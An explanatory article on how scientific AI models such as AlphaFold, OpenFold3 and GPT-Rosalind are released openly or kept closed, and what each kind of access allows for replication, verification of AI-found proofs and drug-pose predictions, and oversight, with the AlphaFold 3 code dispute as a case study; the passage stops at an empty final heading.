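# Open and closed release of scientific AI models: replication, coordination and oversight

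## What can be released, and to whom

A scientific AI model is a computer model that researchers build or use to make predictions, designs or proofs. Many are specialised, such as AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind announced in 2020. It predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chain of amino acids. Working out one difficult shape in the laboratory can take months or years. Other models are general, such as language models, which can search the literature, write analysis code and plan experiments. OpenAI sells a family of language models adapted to biology, called GPT-Rosalind. The debate over releasing scientific models is most developed in biology and drug discovery, where a good prediction can be worth a lot of money and some of the same knowledge could help someone cause harm.

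The main argument for openness is that outsiders can properly reproduce, test and extend a model when they have its training data, code and weights (the numbers that training produces). Groups such as the OpenFold Consortium, a nonprofit alliance of academic labs and companies, make this argument. The main argument for closed release is that a developer who keeps control of a model can earn back its cost and refuse access to people who would misuse it.

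### The parts of a model

A developer can hand over several different things, and each lets an outsider do something different.

A paper describes what a model does and how well it scored. If the description is detailed enough, other groups can attempt a reimplementation, or rebuilding the model without the original code or weights. ByteDance and Chai Discovery did this for AlphaFold 3 within months of its announcement in 2024, according to *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models*, a report in the newsletter Understanding AI.

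Inference code runs a finished model, and training code produces one from data. Inference code makes useful predictions only with the model's weights. An outsider who has both can run the model on private machines, on secret data, as often as the hardware allows, and can fine-tune it by training it further on new data. A developer that releases both loses control of the model, because nobody can recall or patch copies on other people's computers.

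With the training data, others can retrain a model from scratch and check whether test examples also appeared in training. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on public databases, but it did not publish the multiple sequence alignments it had computed from them. These are grids that line up related proteins position by position, and they take a lot of computing time to make. Many groups therefore settled for fine-tuning AlphaFold 2. The OpenFold project instead used four million hours of donated computing time to build a public set of alignments, Understanding AI reports, and wrote its own training code. By retraining the model, the team found that accuracy reached nine-tenths of its final level after only 3% of the training, which they could not have learned from the finished weights.

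Developers can also release outputs alone. The AlphaFold Protein Database, for example, is a free collection of predictions. More than 3 million researchers in over 190 countries have used it, according to Isomorphic Labs (2026), a drug-discovery company that grew out of Google DeepMind. A biologist can look up a protein in the database without running any model. But a database of outputs doesn't help with a protein or drug molecule that nobody has run through the model yet.

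In *Untangling AI Openness*, a 2026 law review article, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma base a legal argument on this kind of separation. Policymakers inherited the words "open" and "closed" from software, where openness depended mostly on access to a single component, the source code. Nobel and colleagues count eight components in AI: computing power, data, source code, weights, system prompts (the standing instructions that a developer gives a language model), operational controls and records, applications, and human labour. Different parties control these components, and opening one may help innovation and harm security, or the reverse, so they call for policy that treats each separately. They fault a 2024 US government report, the later US AI Action Plan and the EU AI Act for more or less equating openness with published weights. They warn that treating openness as all or nothing makes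 an outright ban a realistic option. For example, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have required safety certifications that the most capable open-weight models could not have met.

The article is mainly about large general-purpose models, but its argument fits scientific ones well. Its first example of beneficial openness is AlphaFold, for which it cites the AlphaFold 3 paper. Anyone may use the AlphaFold 3 code, but the weights may not be used commercially, so neither "open" nor "closed" describes the release. The argument is weaker when it treats the components as roughly equal. Unlike the other components, weights carry most of the model's abilities and their release is irreversible, as Nobel and colleagues note when they discuss the California bill, so regulators have a reason to look at weights first.

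### From a paper to the full stack

Isomorphic Labs released only a 27-page technical report for IsoDDE, the drug design engine it announced in February 2026. The company reports that IsoDDE more than doubles the accuracy of AlphaFold 3 on the hardest part of a public benchmark, where the test cases least resemble the training data. The report offers little insight into how to get similar results, according to Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*. Mohammed AlQuraishi of Columbia University, who co-founded OpenFold, called IsoDDE a major advance but complained that "we know nothing of the details". The published scores also need careful interpretation, because the company has built other versions of IsoDDE, including for work with partners, that draw on different data.

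With hosted access, the user sends a question to the developer's servers, through a website or a programming interface, and gets an answer back. AlphaFold 3 has a free server for non-commercial use, which handles a narrower range of small molecules than the full model does. GPT-Rosalind is available to outsiders only through hosted access. OpenAI first offered it to qualified business customers in the United States and, since September 2026, has accepted eligible organisations worldwide. It vets them to guard against biological misuse, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). The current terms, in OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, restrict the model to internal work by approved staff, with a separate plan for labs at US universities. Hosting lets the developer watch for misuse, change the model or switch it off. The user can test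 the answers but cannot inspect the model, and a year later the same web page may run a different version.

Some developers give the weights to approved researchers. The page that accompanies the code for Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 offers the inference code under Apache 2.0, a licence that permits commercial use. To get the weights, researchers must fill in a form, and Google DeepMind decides "at [its] sole discretion" whether to grant access. Each user must get the weights directly from Google, so an approved lab cannot pass them to another lab. Understanding AI notes that users also may not fine-tune the model or distil it, which means training a second model to imitate its answers. These terms change over time, and Google DeepMind's request form still names an older, non-commercial licence for the code.

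A non-commercial licence alone restricts how a model is used but does not require case-by-case approval. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGenome Model Terms of Use*, for example, cover a model that makes predictions from DNA sequences. They prohibit any commercial activity (including academic research on behalf of a company), clinical use and, with some exceptions, training other machine-learning models. These limits apply to the model's outputs as well as its weights. A university lab sponsored by a drug company could easily breach them.

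An open-weight release drops the restriction on commercial use. AlphaFold 2 is the standard example. DeepMind first released the model's weights under a non-commercial licence, but now licenses them under CC BY 4.0, which allows nearly any use as long as users credit the source. DeepMind licenses the released code under Apache 2.0 but has kept the training code private.

A full-stack release adds the training data, training code and evaluation code. The OpenFold Consortium did this in March 2026 for OpenFold3, its reproduction of AlphaFold 3. Both are co-folding models, which predict the joint structure of a protein and the molecules bound to it. The published data include about 13 million sequences with structures predicted by an earlier model, as a substitute for a set that DeepMind made and described in its paper. OpenFold3 is still technically incomplete, and the project's code page,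 *OpenFold3-preview*, labels it a preview and lists full parity with AlphaFold 3 as work still to do.

### Who holds the model

The number of parties that build a model does not determine how many may use it. A single organisation can keep its model to itself, as Isomorphic Labs does, or give it away. In May 2026, Biohub, a research organisation that Priscilla Chan co-founded, released ESMFold2, a structure predictor that it describes as open and offers free to researchers everywhere (Biohub, 2026). It also released the protein language model that ESMFold2 builds on and an atlas of 1.1 billion predicted structures.

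Consortia can also be closed or open. Members of a closed consortium build or fund a model together and keep it, or its best version, to themselves, while members of an open one pay for a model that everyone gets. Governments sometimes pay too. OpenBind, a consortium of universities, research institutes and industry partners, has an £8 million grant from the UK science ministry, according to the University of Oxford's *OpenBind releases first open dataset and AI model for drug discovery* (2026).

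In practice the two kinds of consortium overlap, and OpenFold is the clearest example. Its pharmaceutical members vote on research priorities and can use models internally before the public release. Computing for OpenFold3 cost about $17 million. The newsletter Understanding AI divides that 37 ways, which gives less than half a million dollars each, cheaper than licensing a model from a commercial supplier. The firms also did not want to depend on Google. Understanding AI guesses that they would take exclusive access if they could get it, and that they accept full openness in order to work with academics. That seems right, given what some drug companies have done since.

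Five drug companies, AbbVie, Johnson & Johnson, Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb and Takeda, joined a project to fine-tune OpenFold3 on their own unpublished protein structures. The project is part of the AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network, run by the Berlin company Apheris. It uses federated learning, which keeps each firm's data on its own systems during training, and only the firms that contribute data get the resulting model. Apheris' *AISB Network Expands Federated OpenFold3 Initiative with Three New Pharma Contributors* (2025) lists AlQuraishi's lab at Columbia, which developed much of the open model, as a collaborator on this closed one.

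OpenFold uses the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone build a private product on public work. Copyleft licences, by contrast, require anyone who distributes a derived work to do so on the same open terms. A permissive licence probably makes the project easier for companies to adopt and fund, but it also means that the best version of an open model may end up being proprietary.

The table gives the terms for eight models as they stood in 2026.

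| Model | What is released | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | Weights and inference code, without training code or the original alignments | Anyone, including companies |
| AlphaFold 3 | Inference code, weights and a hosted server | Code: anyone. Weights: non-commercial users whom Google DeepMind approves. Server: non-commercial users |
| OpenFold3 (preview) | Weights, training data, and training, inference and evaluation code | Anyone, including companies; funders get early access |
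| IsoDDE | A technical report | Report: anyone. Model: Isomorphic Labs' own teams, with separate versions for work with partners |
| AISB federated model | A version of OpenFold3 fine-tuned on private structures | The companies that supply the data |
| ESM3 | Weights of an open version | The public, under the developer's licence |
| ESMFold2 | The model, its underlying language model and an atlas of predictions | Researchers everywhere, free of charge |
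| GPT-Rosalind | Hosted use, without weights | Organisations and US university labs that OpenAI approves, for internal work |

A developer can train the open version of a model on different data from its other versions. The company EvolutionaryScale, for example, left certain viral and other pathogen sequences out of the training data for the open-weight release of ESM3, its general protein model, according to the research group Epoch AI.

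### How much biology developers share

These eight models are famous and do not represent the field well. Epoch AI compiled a much larger sample for Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work. It covers 1,196 biology models released since September 2024. The categories in Epoch AI's count overlap because one model can come with several components.

| Component or mode | Share of models |
|---|---|
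| Inference code | 58% |
| Training data | 46% |
| Training code | 28% |
| Weights | 23% |
| Access only through a programming interface | 3.8% |

Only inference code is released for more than half of models, although Epoch AI's summary is that most share their code and data. The gap between code and weights matters more. If 58% of models come with inference code and 23% with weights, then at least 35% have public inference code but no public weights, and an outsider has to train them before using them. Full-stack releases cannot exceed 23% and are probably much rarer, because they also require all the other components.

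Missing weights are a smaller obstacle for biology models than for large language models. Most of the models in the sample are small, and Epoch AI thinks a lack of data limits progress more than a lack of computing power. A lab that has the data and the training code can often afford to retrain the model.

The percentages are best treated as rough, because Epoch AI used language models to sift about 34,000 search results and extract details from the remaining papers, and people fully reviewed only the 72 most notable entries. A paper may also fail to mention weights that its authors put online, so 23% could be an undercount. A larger bias runs in the opposite direction, because the search started from published papers and Epoch AI acknowledges that it has limited insight into what biotech and pharmaceutical companies build in-house. Universities produce most of the models in the sample, but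 companies are far more prominent among the notable ones. The field is therefore likely to be more closed than the count suggests, perhaps especially among its strongest models.

Developers often build on released weights. About one in five models in the sample (253) is a fine-tuned version of an existing model. Of these, 58 start from ESM-2, a family of protein language models, and seven start from AlphaFold 2.

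## What replication needs and what a closed model can still show

Most arguments for open release are based on replication, the idea that other scientists should be able to repeat the work and see whether they get the same result. For AI models, replication can mean at least five different things, and each requires different components from the developer.

| Act | What an outsider needs | What success shows |
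|---|---|---|
| Checking an output | The output and an independent way to test it | This one answer is right |
| Rerunning the model | Weights, inference code and the original inputs and settings, or hosted access to an unchanged version | The published outputs came from the model, and it produces them reliably |
| Reimplementing it | A detailed paper, similar data and computing power | The published description is enough to get the result |
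| Retraining it | The original training data, the training code and computing power | This data and procedure produce a model this good |
| Testing it on new cases | A way to run the model, and cases absent from its training data | The model works beyond its developer's own tests |

A rerun is a fairly weak test because it can repeat the original study's errors. If a model scored well because the test questions were in its training data, it will score just as well the second time. Reimplementation is a stronger test, because mistakes in the original code don't carry over. But a failed reimplementation is hard to interpret, since the paper may have left out a detail or the people rebuilding the model may have made an error. Retraining also allows experiments, such as removing part of the data to see what the model can no longer do. If the developer offers hosted access, researchers can test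 the model on new cases without its weights or code. Without the training data, it is hard to be sure that a case is new, but cases that first appeared after training ended are fairly safe to use.

### The argument for open release

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Other people must be able to check a scientific claim.
2. Checking a claim about a model requires access to that model.
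3. So anyone who makes scientific claims about a model must release it openly.

Few scientists would reject the first premise, and many protested when *Nature* published the AlphaFold 3 paper without the model's code. The second premise covers only claims about a model, such as that it predicts structures correctly 70% of the time, but many of the claims scientists make with a model's help are about something else, such as a protein or a theorem. The conclusion is also stronger than the premises support, because access does not have to mean open release. Hosted access to a fixed version would let outsiders rerun a model and test it on new cases. A supporter of openness therefore has to show that hosted access isn't good enough.

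Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, try to show this for language models. They define a closed model as a system that takes in text, processes it in a hidden way and returns text. With an open-weight model, a user can see the probability it gives to every possible next word. They find three problems with closed models.

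### Versioning

Hosted models often change while keeping the same name, so a researcher's report of how a model behaves may not apply to later versions. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test of whether models can recognise prime numbers, in which scores for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 shifted by as much as 60% between OpenAI's March and June 2023 versions. Developers don't always announce updates, and some products also adapt to each user's past conversations.

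Developers also retire models. In August 2021, OpenAI released Codex, a model that turned written instructions into computer code. *The benefits of open-source AI* (Blankvoort, 2026) reports that nearly a hundred papers used it. In March 2023, OpenAI announced that it would discontinue the model. (It has since reused the name for another product.) This didn't make the papers wrong, and readers can still run any Codex-written programs that the papers included. But readers who depended on the public service could no longer rerun the experiments or try Codex on new tasks, so claims about its performance became very hard to check.

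Blankvoort concludes that researchers should use strictly open-source models wherever possible. This is good advice for a paper about how a model behaves, but it matters less for one that only used Codex to write a program. He also points to a newer form of the problem, the growing use of closed language models as judges of other models' answers. When a developer retires the judge, nobody can grade a new model on the same scale as the old ones.

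A developer could solve most of this by letting users choose an exact version, keeping old versions available for a reasonable period and giving credible assurances that it has done so. As of March 2026, Michaelov and colleagues knew of no provider that did all of this. With open weights, a researcher can keep a copy of the model.

### Credit assignment

Products that offer a language model through a website usually include other components. The developer may have added a hidden system prompt, content filters, web search, a calculator or a hidden reasoning step. The developer also decides how the system picks each word from the model's probabilities, and seldom discloses the method. Small changes to a prompt can greatly alter a model's answers, so even an undisclosed system prompt can distort a comparison. If one product beats another at chemistry questions, it may have a better model or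 just a better search tool.

For now, outsiders have no reliable way to separate a closed model from the rest of the product. Michaelov and colleagues note that a developer could host the bare model, as OpenAI did with the original GPT-3. They also accept that researchers could test and compare whole products if the versions were fixed, without claiming to know why one did better.

### Information restriction

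Closed language models mostly return text, but answering many scientific questions requires more than text. A doctor who uses a model for diagnosis would want to know how confident it is, and most methods of estimating confidence use the probabilities that the model assigns to its answers. Asking the model to state its confidence is no substitute, because the number it writes may not match those probabilities.

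One test of whether a model's text fits the physical world describes a camper who forgot her pillow and fills an old sweater with something instead, which could sensibly be leaves but not water. The researcher checks whether the model gives "leaves" a higher probability than "water", although the model's top answer may be neither. Some interfaces return probabilities for the words the model generates, but Michaelov and colleagues knew of no current closed model that gives them for words the researcher chooses. They also knew of none that reveals its internal states, the intermediate calculations that researchers study to find out how a model works.

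Their conclusions, lightly reworded, are as follows.

| Research goal | Is a closed model enough? | Are open weights enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Showing that some system can do a task | Yes | Yes |
| Producing candidate solutions that others can verify | Yes | Yes |
| Measuring a model's behaviour | Only in principle, if the developer fixes versioning | Yes |
| Comparing models | Only in principle, if the developer also fixes credit assignment | Yes |
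| Explaining a model through its behaviour | Only in principle, if the developer fixes all three problems | Yes |
| Explaining a model through its internal workings | No | Sometimes; the work may also need training data or training code |

The table supports a narrower version of the second premise. Claims about how a model behaves, or why, need more access than developers of closed language models gave in early 2026, but for most of these claims the developer could supply what is missing without publishing the weights. The table fully rules out closed models only for research on a model's internal workings, and even that depends on defining a closed model as one that returns only text. Michaelov and colleagues go too far when they question whether studies of closed models teach anything, because a dated test of a product is still evidence about that product on that date. They accept this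 for research on how chatbots affect people, where the product people use is the right thing to study.

The three problems do not affect all specialised scientific models equally. Versioning affects any hosted model, and also IsoDDE, which has several versions. Credit assignment matters when a structure predictor relies on alignments that a separate program prepares. Information restriction depends on what the developer returns with each prediction.

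### A proof found with an unreleased model

The first two rows of the table matter most in mathematics, where AI systems that only their developers can use have found many new proofs. In December 2026, Google DeepMind published a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of number theory predictions from 1984. An internal version of its Gemini 4 model produced the proof.

Whole numbers break down into primes in only one way. In some larger number systems, called quadratic fields, this rule can fail, and the class group measures how badly. Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted what class groups look like on average. For imaginary quadratic fields (those built from the square root of a negative number), they predicted that the 5-torsion of the class group has an average size of exactly 2. The 5-torsion consists of the elements that give the identity when combined with themselves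 five times. Mathematicians proved the matching statement for 3 in 1971, but for 5 they could not even show that the average stays below some fixed limit, according to 新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026), a Chinese-language news report.

The system that proved it, Cogentic, coordinates many AI agents. The mathematician Carlo Pagano, of DeepMind and Concordia University, guided the work. Cogentic first showed that the average grows at most very slowly, then that it has a fixed limit, and finally that it equals 2. The proof is 191 pages long, and a companion paper with related results is another 70.

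Anyone with the training can read the proof and decide whether it is right, without access to Gemini. Software can also check a proof written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, by testing every step against the stated theorem. DeepMind reports that the main theorems of both papers passed this check with no axioms beyond Lean's standard ones. But on 3 December the public repository contained only the papers and documentation, with a promise to add the Lean code "soon", according to Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026). The code was still missing two days later, according to Faisal's *DeepMind Says Gemini 4 Agents Proved a 42-Year-Old Maths Conjecture* (2026). Outsiders cannot yet repeat the computer check, but they can do so on their own machines once DeepMind posts the files. Faisal is wrong to infer that nobody outside the company can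 check the work and that the conjecture remains unproved, because the written proof is public.

A second Google result from the same week gave readers more to check. Aiger, Har-Peled and Žužić (2026), in *Hadwiger's Covering Conjecture in Three Dimensions*, prove that eight smaller copies of any convex solid can cover it. The best earlier result for solids in general was 14. A Google system running on a model called Gemini 4 Carbon found the proof with little human steering, and a similar system wrote the Lean version, which Faisal says is public. The three authors, one of them at the University of Illinois, checked the mathematics and spent considerable time clarifying the text. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes a similar case with a theorem that mathematicians had already proved. Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote a Lean proof in about eleven days. Readers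 can check the whole proof online, but they can see only selected excerpts of Claude's reasoning.

### What a checked proof leaves out

Checking an output can take a lot of work even when a computer helps. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers that an unreleased model had written. Three days later OpenAI had Lean proofs for about 42% of them and had withdrawn three over a misplaced minus sign, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* (2026). Lean guarantees that a proof establishes the statement written in Lean, but an expert still has to confirm that this statement means the same as the theorem in the paper. Johan Commelin, who directs a project maintaining a library of Lean proofs, told Quanta Magazine that some of OpenAI's Lean proofs appeared to establish weaker statements than the papers did, though he had not confirmed this himself. Mihalis Dafermos, a mathematician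 at Princeton, found several papers in his field too vague to count as proofs.

If outsiders confirm that every proof is correct and matches its theorem, they have verified the results but not replicated the method that produced them. They still cannot check how often the system succeeds, how much a success costs or why the system works.

Correct proofs don't show how many other problems the system failed to solve. In an earlier effort on Paul Erdős's open problems, DeepMind found that only 6.5% of 200 graded candidate solutions were "meaningfully correct", according to *LeanMarathon* (2026). Outsiders know this only because DeepMind published it. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups, or about one group for every eleven problems.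 Nobody outside OpenAI can rerun the model to confirm that rate or test whether it would hold for problems someone else picked.

Figures for computing time have the same weakness. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, from OpenAI, says the average result took roughly as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. If that average leaves out failures, and a failed attempt uses about as much computing as a successful one, each group of results actually took closer to thirty hours. DeepMind published results for each problem for its comparable system, AlphaProof Nexus, so readers can assess it somewhat better. *h1* (2026) uses those results to compare another theorem prover with AlphaProof Nexus on Erdős problems. To match DeepMind's figures, it leaves batches of attempts that produced no proof out of the average cost. Because this can make a system that usually fails look cheap, *h1* reports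 success rates separately.

*Eureka* (2026) describes a theorem prover that runs on an open-weight model and uses open-source search software, Lean tools and a verifier. On PutnamBench, a set of competition problems, it costs $0.17 per problem, including every failed attempt. Because these components are open, anyone can measure the cost again, although the records of the original runs are available only on request.

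It is even harder to check from outside why a method works. The mathematical idea behind the Cohen–Lenstra proof is public, so other mathematicians can use it. Cogentic paired each element *x* of the 5-torsion with *y* = 2*x*. This gives 2*y* = 4*x* = −*x*, because 5*x* = 0, so two simple relations can replace one more complicated one. 新智元 reports that Pagano worked out the central idea only after Cogentic had finished the proof. He then extended the approach to all odd primes, and the agents used it to prove further results.

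But readers cannot tell why Cogentic found the idea. It sends many agents in different directions, has others attack each draft on the assumption that every step is wrong, and keeps a record of verified intermediate results. Perhaps all of this was necessary, or perhaps Gemini 4 would have found the proof with much less help. Finding out would require removing parts and running the system again. *Eureka* recounts a test of this kind in DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus study. The full system solved nine open Erdős problems, and a simple loop of writing a proof and checking it in Lean solved the same nine, though at a higher cost on the hardest ones. Without that comparison, readers might well have credited the successes to the more elaborate design.

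Some mathematicians object to closed models even when the proofs are right. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), by an advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study, asks AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other scientists can't use. Its main concern is human understanding. By long custom, people who publish a proof understand it, have verified it and answer questions about it. A company can now publish a proof that none of its staff can explain. OpenAI drew on the group's other advice but rejected this request, arguing that it has to evaluate internal models on mathematics to build better tools for scientists. Releasing the weights would not fully meet the concern, because people can misunderstand a proof from an open model just as easily.

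### A predicted drug pose

Verifying a result is much harder in drug discovery. A co-folding model may predict that a candidate drug sits in a certain pocket of a protein at a certain angle, which chemists call its pose. Software can reject a pose in which atoms overlap, but it cannot confirm that the drug binds that way. Someone has to make the protein and the compound and determine their joint structure in a laboratory.

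A pose is still a solution that others can verify, so by the table above a closed model is enough to produce one. But users need to know more about the model when its solutions are hard to verify. A mathematician with a complete, checked proof doesn't need to know how often the system fails. A chemist choosing which of fifty compounds to make has to decide before any laboratory test, and the best guide is how often the model has been right about similar molecules. That is a claim about the model, and outsiders can check it only if someone runs the model on new cases. The argument for access is therefore much stronger in drug discovery than in mathematics.

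A developer can let outsiders check a model's predictions without releasing the model. In CASP, a regular competition in protein structure prediction, the organisers hand out sequences whose structures are not yet public, teams submit predictions, and independent assessors score them. AlphaFold 2 earned its reputation at CASP in 2020, before DeepMind released its code. A blind test measures accuracy well, but only on the cases the organisers choose and for the version the developer enters. A company's private test set also measures accuracy only on the cases chosen for it, and outsiders cannot repeat the test.

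### Why open weights are not enough

Publishing the weights solves the versioning problem and much of the other two, but does not guarantee replication. Without the training data, a user cannot rule out that a model scored well because it had memorized the test material. Studying how the data shaped the model may also require copies saved during training, or several training runs that start from different random numbers. Michaelov and colleagues name three families of language models, Pythia, OLMo and SmolLM, that come with data, training code and saved copies from training.

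The same weights can also produce different outputs depending on the hardware, software versions and numerical precision used, so a careful paper reports these along with the code. The host of open weights can also take them down. Researchers can save a copy in case this happens, but some licences, such as AlphaFold 3's, forbid sharing it with a lab that wants to rerun the work.

Computing power is the most expensive obstacle to replication, but how expensive depends on the kind. Running an open-weight model has become fairly cheap, and Michaelov and colleagues point to public facilities in the United States and Europe where researchers can examine the internal states of widely used models for free. Retraining is much more expensive, and few groups could match OpenFold3's computing budget just to check someone else's result. For the largest models, the right to retrain is useful mainly to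 well-funded companies and consortia.

Researchers who use models also leave things out of their own papers. Siddiq, Islam-Gomes and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Software Engineering*, examined 640 papers that applied language models to software engineering. They looked for seven kinds of obstacle: problems with code, data, documentation, the computing environment, versions, the model itself, and access or legal terms. Gaps persisted despite modest improvement in recent years. Some conferences award badges to papers that supply their materials, but Siddiq and colleagues found that a badge often showed only that the files existed and was not a reliable sign that they would run or still work years later.

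## AlphaFold 3: what happened when a model was withheld

In July 2021 DeepMind released AlphaFold 2 with its inference code and weights. Other researchers soon set up their own servers, ran the model on huge numbers of proteins and adapted it to design new ones. On 8 May 2024 Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs published AlphaFold 3 in *Nature* without code or weights. Readers got pseudocode, which outlines the algorithms but can't be run on a computer, and a free web server for non-commercial use.

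The server at first allowed each user ten predictions a day, and later twenty. It accepted only small molecules from a fixed list, so users could not enter their own drug candidates. AlphaFold 3's main advance over AlphaFold 2 was predicting how proteins fit together with other molecules, including drugs. Outsiders therefore could not test how well it did this for new drug candidates, which mattered most to drug researchers.

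### The letter and the journal's reply

Within a week, Wankowicz, Beltrao and eight other scientists sent *Nature* a letter titled *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*. They complained first about peer review. One of them, Roland Dunbrack of Fox Chase Cancer Center, had reviewed the AlphaFold 3 paper for the journal and repeatedly asked for the code without getting it. They also objected that the server was too restricted for anyone to check the paper's broad claims. Turning the pseudocode into a working model would take "months of effort", and the results would still be hard to validate fully. They accepted that companies may profit from their inventions, but thought this level of disclosure suited a company website, not a scientific journal. More than 1,000 people had signed the letter by the end of May, according to the trade magazine GEN.

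Some readers found the complaint excessive. One commenter under Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* calculated that a dozen students with accounts could run 7,000 predictions a month. That is a fair response to complaints about the daily cap, but extra accounts don't help anyone whose molecule isn't on the server's list.

*Nature*'s editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, told Retraction Watch that the journal's policy allows exceptions, and that it then works with authors on alternatives such as pseudocode, which reviewers also receive. In an editorial on 22 May, the journal added that most of the world's research is privately funded and never appears in peer-reviewed journals. It wanted companies to submit their work and thought that this required engaging with them. Johnson (2024), in *Why AlphaFold 3 needs to be open source*, replied that he could not see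 how anyone would verify research without the necessary tools. AlQuraishi, of OpenFold, complained to GEN of a double standard, since journals expect academics to provide their code.

The journal's argument has some merit. The AlphaFold 3 paper described the method in enough detail for other groups to rebuild most of it, and a company blog post might not have. But this only supports publishing without public code, and doesn't explain why the reviewers had no code either. DeepMind could have given them confidential access to a working copy at little commercial risk, and *Nature* could have made that a condition of publication. DeepMind had published AlphaFold 2 in *Nature* with its code, so private funding alone can't have been the obstacle.

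### Commerce and biosecurity

DeepMind and *Nature* gave different reasons for withholding the code, and DeepMind's was commercial. According to Johnson, Pushmeet Kohli, who leads DeepMind's science work, told a reporter that the company had to balance access for scientists against "not compromising Isomorphic's ability to pursue commercial drug discovery". Isomorphic Labs was already using AlphaFold 3 on its own drug projects and with pharmaceutical partners.

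Skipper listed biosecurity among the factors that *Nature* weighs in decisions about code, but did not say that it had determined this one. DeepMind's own statements suggested that it had not. John Jumper, a senior author of the paper, reportedly told the press that the two companies had consulted more than 50 experts in biosecurity, bioethics and AI safety, and had concluded that the benefits to science far outweighed the added biosecurity risk.

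Johnson compares the case with AlphaMissense, a DeepMind model from 2023 that helps researchers understand rare genetic diseases. DeepMind published the code for AlphaMissense but withheld parts of the model to prevent unsafe uses. Outsiders could study the method and, with enough effort, rebuild it. DeepMind did nearly the opposite with AlphaFold 3, letting the public use the model through a server but withholding the code.

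The form researchers now use to request the AlphaFold 3 weights also suggests that commerce was the main reason for withholding them. Google DeepMind asks applicants for their name, country and organisation, and for a website proving that the organisation exists. On a second page, it asks whether they will share the weights with colleagues, according to instructions from Boston University. It does not ask on either page what they plan to study. The form can screen out companies, but it would do little to stop a university researcher with bad intentions.

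### The terms of the November 2024 release

Within days of the letter, Kohli and Max Jaderberg of Isomorphic Labs said they were working on a release for academic use within six months. They kept roughly to that. On 11 November 2024 DeepMind put the code online and began to offer the weights on request, according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use* (2024). The code originally had a non-commercial licence, CC BY-NC-SA 4.0, which DeepMind later replaced with Apache 2.0. The terms for the weights are much stricter:

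- Only non-commercial organisations may use them. These are universities, non-profits, research institutes, and educational, journalism and government bodies.
- Nobody may use the weights or the model's predictions in connection with commercial activity, including research on behalf of a company.
- Nobody may use the predictions to train a similar structure-prediction model.
- Users may share the weights within their own organisation, under the terms, but not outside it.
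- Users may publish, share and adapt predictions if they clearly mark any changes, and the same restrictions then apply to whoever receives them.
- Nobody may use the model or its predictions for clinical purposes.

Each file of weights contains an identifier tied to the request form, and Google may keep records of downloads to investigate breaches. Universities can be stricter than the terms require. Boston University tells each researcher to request a personal copy, which takes between a few hours and a few days.

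The restrictions on predictions may matter more than those on the weights. If a university lab publishes an AlphaFold 3 prediction of a drug target, a company can read the paper but is not allowed to use the predicted structure in its own drug programme. Teams that wanted to rebuild the model also could not use AlphaFold 3 to generate training data and had to use older models instead.

### Five reimplementations

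Other groups had started publishing their own versions before DeepMind released the weights. The table lists the five best known, with the date of each one's first preprint or, for OpenFold3, first release.

| Model | Date | What the developer has released |
|---|---|---|
| HelixFold3 (Baidu) | August 2024 | Weights and inference code, for academic research |
| Chai-1 (Chai Discovery) | October 2024 | Weights and inference code |
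| Boltz-1 (MIT) | November 2024 | Weights, with the code for training and fine-tuning |
| Protenix (ByteDance) | January 2025 | Weights, training code and prepared training data |
| OpenFold3 (OpenFold Consortium) | October 2025 | Weights and inference code at first; the training data and the rest of the full stack in March 2026 |

The letter's forecast of "months of effort" was about right for the first attempts but too optimistic for an exact copy. In Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions*, Woody Sherman, who chairs OpenFold's executive committee, says that some of the tricks behind AlphaFold 3 existed only in its creators' heads. Some were technical settings that neither the code nor the paper's supplement specifies. For example, Neurosnap's *OpenFold3* explains that the OpenFold team had to infer how many steps some training stages lasted.

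How closely the copies match AlphaFold 3 depends on the task. For small molecules, some are about as good. *Pearl* (2025), a report on a rival closed model, gives results on a large public benchmark, counting a prediction as correct if it is physically possible and puts the molecule within 2 ångströms (about the width of two hydrogen atoms) of its true position. AlphaFold 3 got 74.4% right and Boltz-1x, a version of Boltz-1, got 74.3%. The OpenFold3 preview matched AlphaFold 3 on single RNA molecules. Tamarind Bio's *OpenFold3 and The Future of Protein Folding* reports that the preview also did about as well on small molecules that somewhat resembled the training data, but worse on the most unfamiliar ones. Tamarind Bio is a consortium member, which makes its report of this weakness more believable.

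The copies differ far more on antibodies, the immune proteins behind many of the best-selling drugs. In July 2026 Aureka, a small company based in California and Shanghai, released an open co-folding model called OpenDDE. Its developers tested it and several other models on 164 recently published structures of antibodies bound to their targets. *Folding, Reasoning, and Scaling with Open-source Drug Discovery Engine* (2026) reports that Chai-1 predicted an acceptable structure for 16.7% of the interfaces, OpenFold3 for 21.9%, Boltz-1 for 25.0%, a later version of Protenix for 50.0% and OpenDDE for 66.4%. The OpenFold Consortium has made antibodies a priority for 2026.

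### What the duplicated work cost

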